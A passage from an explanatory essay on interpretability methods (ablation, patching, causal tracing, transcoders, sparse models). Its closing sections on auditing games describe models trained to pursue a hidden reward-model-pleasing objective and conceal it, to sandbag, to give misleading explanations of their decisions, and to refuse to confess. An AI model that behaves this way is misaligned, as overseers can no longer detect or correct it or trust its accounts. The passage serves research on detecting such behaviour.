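Removing a component that normally does important work may have little effect because others can take over, as backup heads did for the name movers in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

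Replacing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the most likely answer. It also made some later MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's score, lower it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backup comes from dropout, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so there must be another cause.

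Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They compared the change in the right token's logit when they removed a head with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so someone relying on ablation would see only 40% of the head's contribution.

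Some of this compensation doesn't come from other heads or neurons at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, then with no other response from the network

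$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

With an original logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. A 2% change in the divisor has offset more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. This offset is a by-product of the arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the model has backup components.

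In other cases, ablation gives the right answer and the direct effect is misleading. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is the head's net effect. Now suppose there is no such neuron, but a backup head adds 0.7 when the first head is missing. Removing the first head again lowers the logit by 0.3, although it contributed the full 1 in a normal run. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to record what the later parts contribute with and without the head.

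This kind of cancellation also happens in unaltered models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five families, many layers partly reversed what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two additions have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern emerged during training. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that this helps explain why steering often requires such large multiples of a vector. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so the circuits found in it may be a poor guide to newer models on this point.

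Ablation is less accurate when other components compensate for the one removed, but it is still useful because the compensation is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they will still stand out, even if ablation greatly understates their effects. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components, because the amount of compensation varies a lot from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes improves the prediction.

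Researchers can reduce these problems by holding the divisor fixed and by not setting activations to zero, because zeroing disturbs the length of the residual stream most. They can also test a component on a wider range of text. The backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names in other kinds of text even in the intact model, so "backup" describes only their role in one type of sentence.

### Patching through a route that is normally unused

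Instead of replacing a whole activation, researchers often replace only its component along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ the activation in the current run and $h'$ the activation in the other run, the patched activation is

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work perfectly and still point to the wrong place. Their example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes

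$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The output always equals the input, and the third unit carries the signal. The first unit also holds $x$, but its outgoing weight is zero. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the current input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5. Replacing the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the first two units, adds 2 to both of them. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching either of these units by itself would not have changed the output. The combined patch works because the first unit differs between the two runs and the second is connected to the output.

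Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the position of the repeated name in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

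| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part of a direction is the part disconnected from the name movers. The direction found there passes both checks. The direction found in the MLP layer fails both. It loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. The researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

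Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They applied the test in the table's second row to the small network's third unit, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which everyone agrees is the right one. It splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction fails the test.

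The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, which is better than the right direction's score. Makelov and colleagues' code first rescales the connected part to length 1, and then both directions give 5. Either way, this test can't identify the right direction in the small network. Checking whether the patched state is off-distribution doesn't help either, because the network never produces (1, 0, 5) or (3, 2, 1). A better reason to prefer the third unit is that it can equal 5 in ordinary runs, while the second unit is always 0.

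Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their small network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden values can make the two directions swap roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and that these parts have different functions. The case against the MLP direction therefore depends on the assumption that the model's components are meaningful units, which is reasonable but can't be tested by patching one direction.

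Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. They note that halving a logit difference may only lower a probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. In GPT-2 small, though, the average difference is about 3.5, so a reduction of 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. An effect of that size could easily convince a researcher that the layer matters.

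The two groups disagree, but their advice is compatible. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers add at that position passes through it, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output. Wu and colleagues recommend training the search on many examples and testing it on different ones. Patching the whole component is another check that takes little compute, and in GPT-2 small it would have immediately raised doubts about the MLP direction.

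### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Researchers use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in a model. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and noise lowers this to 0.001. Places where restoring the activations recovers much of the lost probability presumably carry information about the fact.

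In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find the states that matter most for recalling facts. They then developed ROME, which writes a new fact into the weights of one MLP layer. On average, the edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, in line with the tracing results. They took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

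Hase and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether tracing shows where to edit, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. If it does, editing a layer should work better for the facts traced to that layer. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

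Part of the reason may be that ROME nearly always works, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer when the input was noisy. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

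They conclude that tracing where a model stores information is different from finding an edit that changes its output. An engineer who wants the lender's program to give a score of 15 instead of 6 can change the stored income or add 9 at the last step. Adding 9 works just as well, but it doesn't show that the last step stores the income.

Makelov and colleagues found a way that editing a language model could give a false explanation of where it stores a fact. In many layers of GPT2-XL, a ROME edit had nearly the same effect as changing the activations along one direction, and that change stopped working when they removed the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by using a normally inactive pathway through a layer, even if the layer didn't store the original fact.

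Newer results suggest that the link between causal tracing effects and editing success depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers where tracing effects were small. Two other ways of locating facts in Dream agreed with causal tracing, so the weak correlation doesn't mean the tracing was wrong.

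*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) casts more doubt on tracing itself. Tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a claim about one particular layer is too precise, even if tracing identifies the right broad region.

These results mean that a successful edit is poor evidence for where a fact is stored, though they don't show that causal tracing fails to find what a model normally uses. They also count against the fourth premise in this case, because people editing GPT-J do better by always choosing the same early-to-middle layers than by tracing each fact first.

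### More than one explanation that fits

Even a carefully tested explanation may not be the only one that passes. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives in small networks and found four kinds:

- Different circuits in the same network can each reproduce its behaviour.
- One circuit can have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms can pass the interchange tests on the same network.
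- One algorithm can match different parts of the activations.

One could reply that a good explanation need not be unique, a possibility that Méloux and colleagues also discuss. If two explanations predict the same result for every permitted intervention, they may differ only in how they describe the model. If their predictions differ, an experiment can distinguish them, though someone has to devise it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents an algorithm that compares models without choosing between explanations, and applies it to both toy and pre-trained language models. An auditor who wants to know what one model computes still has to choose between the explanations.

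Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows an algorithm by using a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. The test would then reveal nothing about the network.

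The earlier interchange test with the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 9 shows how this can happen. The output should be 12 if the network adds $x$ and $y$ first, and 15 if it adds $y$ and $z$ first. But a network could instead turn the digits into a single code number, such as 123, and look up the answer in a table.

An unrestricted mapping can decode 123 and 459 into their digits, build the code 453 and put it into the network, which outputs 12. Another mapping can build 159 and get 15. Both algorithms pass because the mappings separate the digits, even though the network never adds anything. The researcher could not detect this by checking for off-distribution states, since the network uses the codes 453 and 159 all the time.

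The trick fails if the mapping has to be linear. The hidden state is a single number, so a linear mapping can only treat it as one direction. Replacing the value along that direction sets the hidden state to 459, and the network outputs 18, which matches neither algorithm. Most researchers use linear mappings because they hypothesize that models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

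That hypothesis may not hold for every network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses small recurrent networks that use clearly non-linear representations to repeat sequences of symbols. A linear search could miss their real mechanism. The paper also reports that nobody had yet found a pre-trained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. It relates the problem to which operations on a network should count as evidence for an algorithm.

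Other restrictions can help when a linear mapping is too narrow. Researchers can limit the mapping's complexity before they see the results, and they can fit it on some inputs and test it on others. They can also repeat the search on a network with random weights. If they find the algorithm there too with the same kind of mapping, then finding it in the trained network is no evidence that training produced it.

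## Rebuilding the model so that it can be explained

Patching and steering change some of a model's internal values during a run but not its structure, so researchers still have to explain whatever parts training produced. Many of these parts are hard to explain. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Some researchers therefore change the structure itself, either by replacing parts of a trained model with more readable ones or by training a new model with a design meant to keep it readable.

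An explanation of a rebuilt model is true of the original only if the two compute in the same way. Matching outputs are not enough to show this, because two models can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector but not how a layer computes the next one. A feature on one side of an MLP layer may affect a feature on the other through thousands of neurons, each applying a non-linear function. To address this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder. A transcoder is a wider layer that predicts the MLP layer's output from its input, with only a few units (again called features) active at a time.

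Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at Anthropic called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

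where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error at all layers plus a penalty on active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

### The replacement model and its graph

Using the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP layer gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model on varied text, leaving out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence so that easy cases did not inflate the result. The two models agreed on the most likely next token in 50% of the remaining cases. Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts for the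 tasks it studied.

A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model and record its attention weights and the divisors it uses for normalisation. They then hold these fixed.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
3. At each layer and position, they add a constant error term, which is the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

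The result reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the outputs would still match if its features were all zero and the error terms supplied everything.

With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of what earlier parts supply. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

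$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 1.5. If a "capital" feature contributes 1 and an error term 0.5, the total is 3, and half of it comes from "Texas".

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes, which represent input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour the graph explains.

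### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas.

The researchers labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them and grouped similar ones by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped Texas.

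They then tested this account on the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals.

Next, they took the "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence for the intermediate step because the answer changed while the prompt still said "Dallas". Queries alone could not have provided this evidence, since a model that had memorised a direct link from each city to its state capital would also answer both prompts correctly.

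Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. The interventions hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. The interventions also tend to use stronger activations than occur naturally, which may put the model in an off-distribution state.

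Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more broadly by removing each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect in the original model. When they made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, so a short path in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

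Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason they did not get more is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the answer came from the token "B" but not how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. Error terms can also hide the mechanism. When a request to write malware was spelled in a garbled way, error terms made up almost all the nodes on the garbled words, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

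The replacement score measures this second problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that does not pass through error terms. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes a newer cross-layer design that scores 0.04 higher than its per-layer counterpart.

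### How a replacement can skip a step

Suppose the first MLP layer of a small model turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and the second turns "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could learn one feature for each step, but it could also learn a single "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. The single feature would still give the right output for both layers, and the penalty on active features could favour it because it replaces two features with one.

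The graph would then show "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin". Replacing "Texas" with "California" between the layers would change the original model's answer but not the replacement model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy model that performs logical operations by a known mechanism. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour.

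Ameisen and colleagues had recognised the risk that the transcoder could reach the final answer by a different route from the original model. To reduce this risk, they train it on a broad range of text and make it match the MLP output at every layer. They accept that this guarantees nothing, and they treat the graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model.

The second part of this defence is stronger. In the small example above, the transcoder matches every layer and is still wrong, but one intervention on the original model would expose the mistake. The "Sacramento" result is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step, even if the transcoder is flawed. A path that nobody has tested in the original model has much less support.

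### Neurons as an alternative

The replacement may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction to the layer's output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of models built from transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

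They also compared transcoder features with neurons. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for over half of all feature activations. These features tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random seed. The other features varied more and didn't match how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. It is therefore doubtful that they are parts of the original mechanism, though they can still represent something real in the text. When the researchers looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

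### Training with most weights at zero

If people use the readable model itself, nobody has to show that it matches some other model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Sparse weights also avoid the interference found in transcoders, where nearly all features have some connection weight to one another, even if they are never active together. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* recommends weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure there is no such interference.

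After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. It also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the network.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and measured how readable they were using 20 tasks. Each task has two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. For each task, an algorithm learns which nodes to keep by penalising both errors on the task and the number of nodes kept, and it fixes every other node at its average activation. The kept nodes form a circuit, whose size is the number of non-zero weights between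 them.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits that were equally accurate on the tasks but came from dense models, which have ordinary, mostly non-zero weights. The sparse and dense models predicted code about equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

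Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did, even with all its nodes in place. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A black-box tester could have tried long lists, but understanding the circuit gave the researchers a specific reason to do so.

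Training and using sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability need. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply whole blocks of numbers and can't easily skip zeros scattered among them. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but not to close the gap, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

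Training a transcoder takes much less compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours to train on a single H100, a common AI chip.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Because sparse models need so much compute, people will go on using dense ones, so it still matters whether the rebuilt model explains the original. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. The training penalises poor translations. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises them if their output differs from the dense model's. Each model therefore has to be able to continue from the other's intermediate results,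 which is a stricter requirement than producing the same outputs.

They tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

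Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that the translated direction affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes the quotation type in the same way as the sparse one. Both kinds of model also make the same mistake on long lists, which suggests a shared mechanism, but they could be failing for different reasons. Gao and colleagues hope that the same kinds of circuit will turn up in sparse and dense models, so that studying sparse models shows researchers what to look for in dense ones. They also suggest saving compute by training a bridged sparse model only on an important type of behaviour, such as deception.

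### Circuits that come from the pruning

An explanation of a sparse model may still not describe the whole model, because researchers read the circuit after removing most of the model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller, but also found circuits that don't reflect what the whole model does.

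In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsensical task correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using only pairs of one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the whole model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. One node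 indicated the first name's gender in the pruned circuit, but in the whole model its final value did not depend on that name.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but he thinks averages might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. When they removed only the circuit from the whole model, performance on the task fell sharply. This shows that the circuit's nodes matter, but they could still play a different role in the whole model than in the isolated circuit. A commenter on Drori's post suggested removing random or deliberately unfavourable sets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't pass just because the effects of the removed nodes happen to cancel out.

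Other work from 2026 looks for units to explain that are smaller or need fewer resources. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models could be interpreted individually, which was not true of dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many MLP neurons are active at once. Most of its neurons have a clear meaning, and its results suggest that making the model moderately wider can offset the loss in performance. Because researchers can read these neurons directly, they can also use the model to check whether methods for finding features recover the right ones.

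## Comparisons of internal tools with questioning the model

The fourth premise of the case for working inside a model is that internal methods work better than black-box methods given equal effort, or require fewer resources. Studies of circuits and transcoders provide little evidence for this, because they rarely measure what a good tester could have found by questioning the model. Other researchers have tested it directly by training a hidden behaviour into a model, giving the model to investigators with different tools, and counting how often each investigator discovers the behaviour. They call this test an auditing game, and a tool's uplift is how much better the same investigator does with it than without it.

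### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to give whatever answers it expected a reward model to score highly, even when those answers were worse for the user. (A reward model grades answers during training.) They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three teams found it, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

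The three successful teams had the model's training data as well as access to its internals, and the fourth had neither, so this result is not clear evidence for the value of internal access. A team that finds suspicious documents in the training data can guess the objective without looking at any activations. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team.

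Access to the internals did help somewhat. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active. In another game, where models hid their abilities, the UK AI Security Institute found black-box methods largely ineffective, while further training and linear probes showed some promise.

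Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Later studies therefore mostly use AI agents instead, which can run the same audit many times with one tool changed.

### When a tool gets credit for a good question

Suppose one auditor uses a list of SAE features to work out that a lender's model refuses anyone without a steady job, while a second auditor, who has only a list of the model's decisions, fails to find the rule. If the model would have named the rule when asked, the features appear to help only because the second auditor didn't ask. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder.

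They prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the record of queries and answers, $V$ any explanation the investigator got by asking, and $W$ the tool's output. The task is to predict the model's yes-or-no answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows $D$ and $V$, and $A_1$ the accuracy of the best one that also knows $W$. Then

$$A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

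The quantity $I$ is the information that the tool's output gives about the answer beyond what the investigator already has. If the record and the explanation already determine the answer, $I$ is zero and the tool cannot improve the best prediction.

For example, suppose an investigator puts the probability of "yes" at 0.6 and so predicts "yes", which is right 60% of the time. A tool moves this probability to 0.8 in half of all cases and to 0.4 in the other half. The best predictor is then right 80% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, or 70% overall, a gain of 10 points. The proof uses the fact that this gain cannot exceed the average movement in probability, which is 0.2 here. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average movement based on how much information the tool provides. In this case that is about 0.086 in natural units, which allows a gain of up to 21 points.

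The bound applies only to a perfect predictor. A real investigator may overlook a pattern in the record until a tool draws attention to it. The measured gain can then exceed the bound, even though the tool has provided no information beyond the record.

### 720 models with planted rules

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each copy learned a rule for one kind of decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation violates a safety policy. Every case has ten named fields, and each rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of them. For instance, a model might answer "yes" only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

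A third of the models learned only to give the answers. Another third also learned to explain each answer truthfully. The rest learned to give a confident explanation that cites fields the rule doesn't use.

GPT-5.1 then received ten random cases with the model's answers, plus one tool's output on the same cases, and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's answers on 90 other cases. The scores below are the percentages of predictions that matched the model's answers.

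| What the investigator had besides ten examples | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

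The researchers got the model's explanation by starting its reply with its own answer and the word "because" and letting it continue. Relevance patching scores each field with a form of relevance propagation. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to activations from an earlier layer, which gives the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

When the model explained itself truthfully, questioning it worked best. When it gave no useful explanation, relevance patching added 4.7 points and plain gradients added 2.9. When its explanation was misleading, trusting it made the predictions slightly worse than ignoring it. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any of the three conditions.

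The two successful methods were better at finding the right fields than these scores suggest. A combined measure of whether the inferred rule named the right fields rose from 61.6 to 78.4 with relevance patching. But a rule also has cut-offs, and a high score for "price" doesn't show whether the model's cut-off is $30,000 or $60,000. For rules with four fields, relevance patching improved the choice of fields by 22.7 points but the predictions by only 3.6.

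Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed by measuring what influenced each tool's score for a field in 80 of the car models. Whether the rule used the field explained 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching scores, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. It explained only 2.3% of the variation in logit lens scores, while the field's identity explained 46.8%. The logit lens detects that the model is processing "brand", which the model does whether or not brand affects the decision.

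The 4.7-point gain may overstate what access to the internals contributed. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program without that access. The rules were decision trees, and the program used this fact by taking a vote among random trees consistent with the ten examples. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations. On the models with misleading explanations, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. GPT-5.1 therefore hadn't used all the information in the examples, and relevance patching may have helped partly by making up for that.

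The investigators also couldn't choose their ten cases. A tester with ordinary query access could change one field at a time and see whether the answer flips, which is close to what a gradient estimates. With only three examples, relevance patching led by about 10 points, and the gap narrowed with more examples. So in this experiment, gradients mainly reduced the number of queries needed, which is much more useful when queries are scarce than when they are plentiful.

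Better use of the same tools helped only a little. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours and around $600 trying to improve the investigator. The agent tried 78 versions, including some that used attention weights and hidden states. The best version improved accuracy by one or two points over relevance patching and used no new kind of internal information.

### An auditor that can hold a conversation

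AuditBench is closer to a real audit, because the investigator can talk to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, the stricter of which used confessions as examples of what not to do. These combinations produced 56 models.

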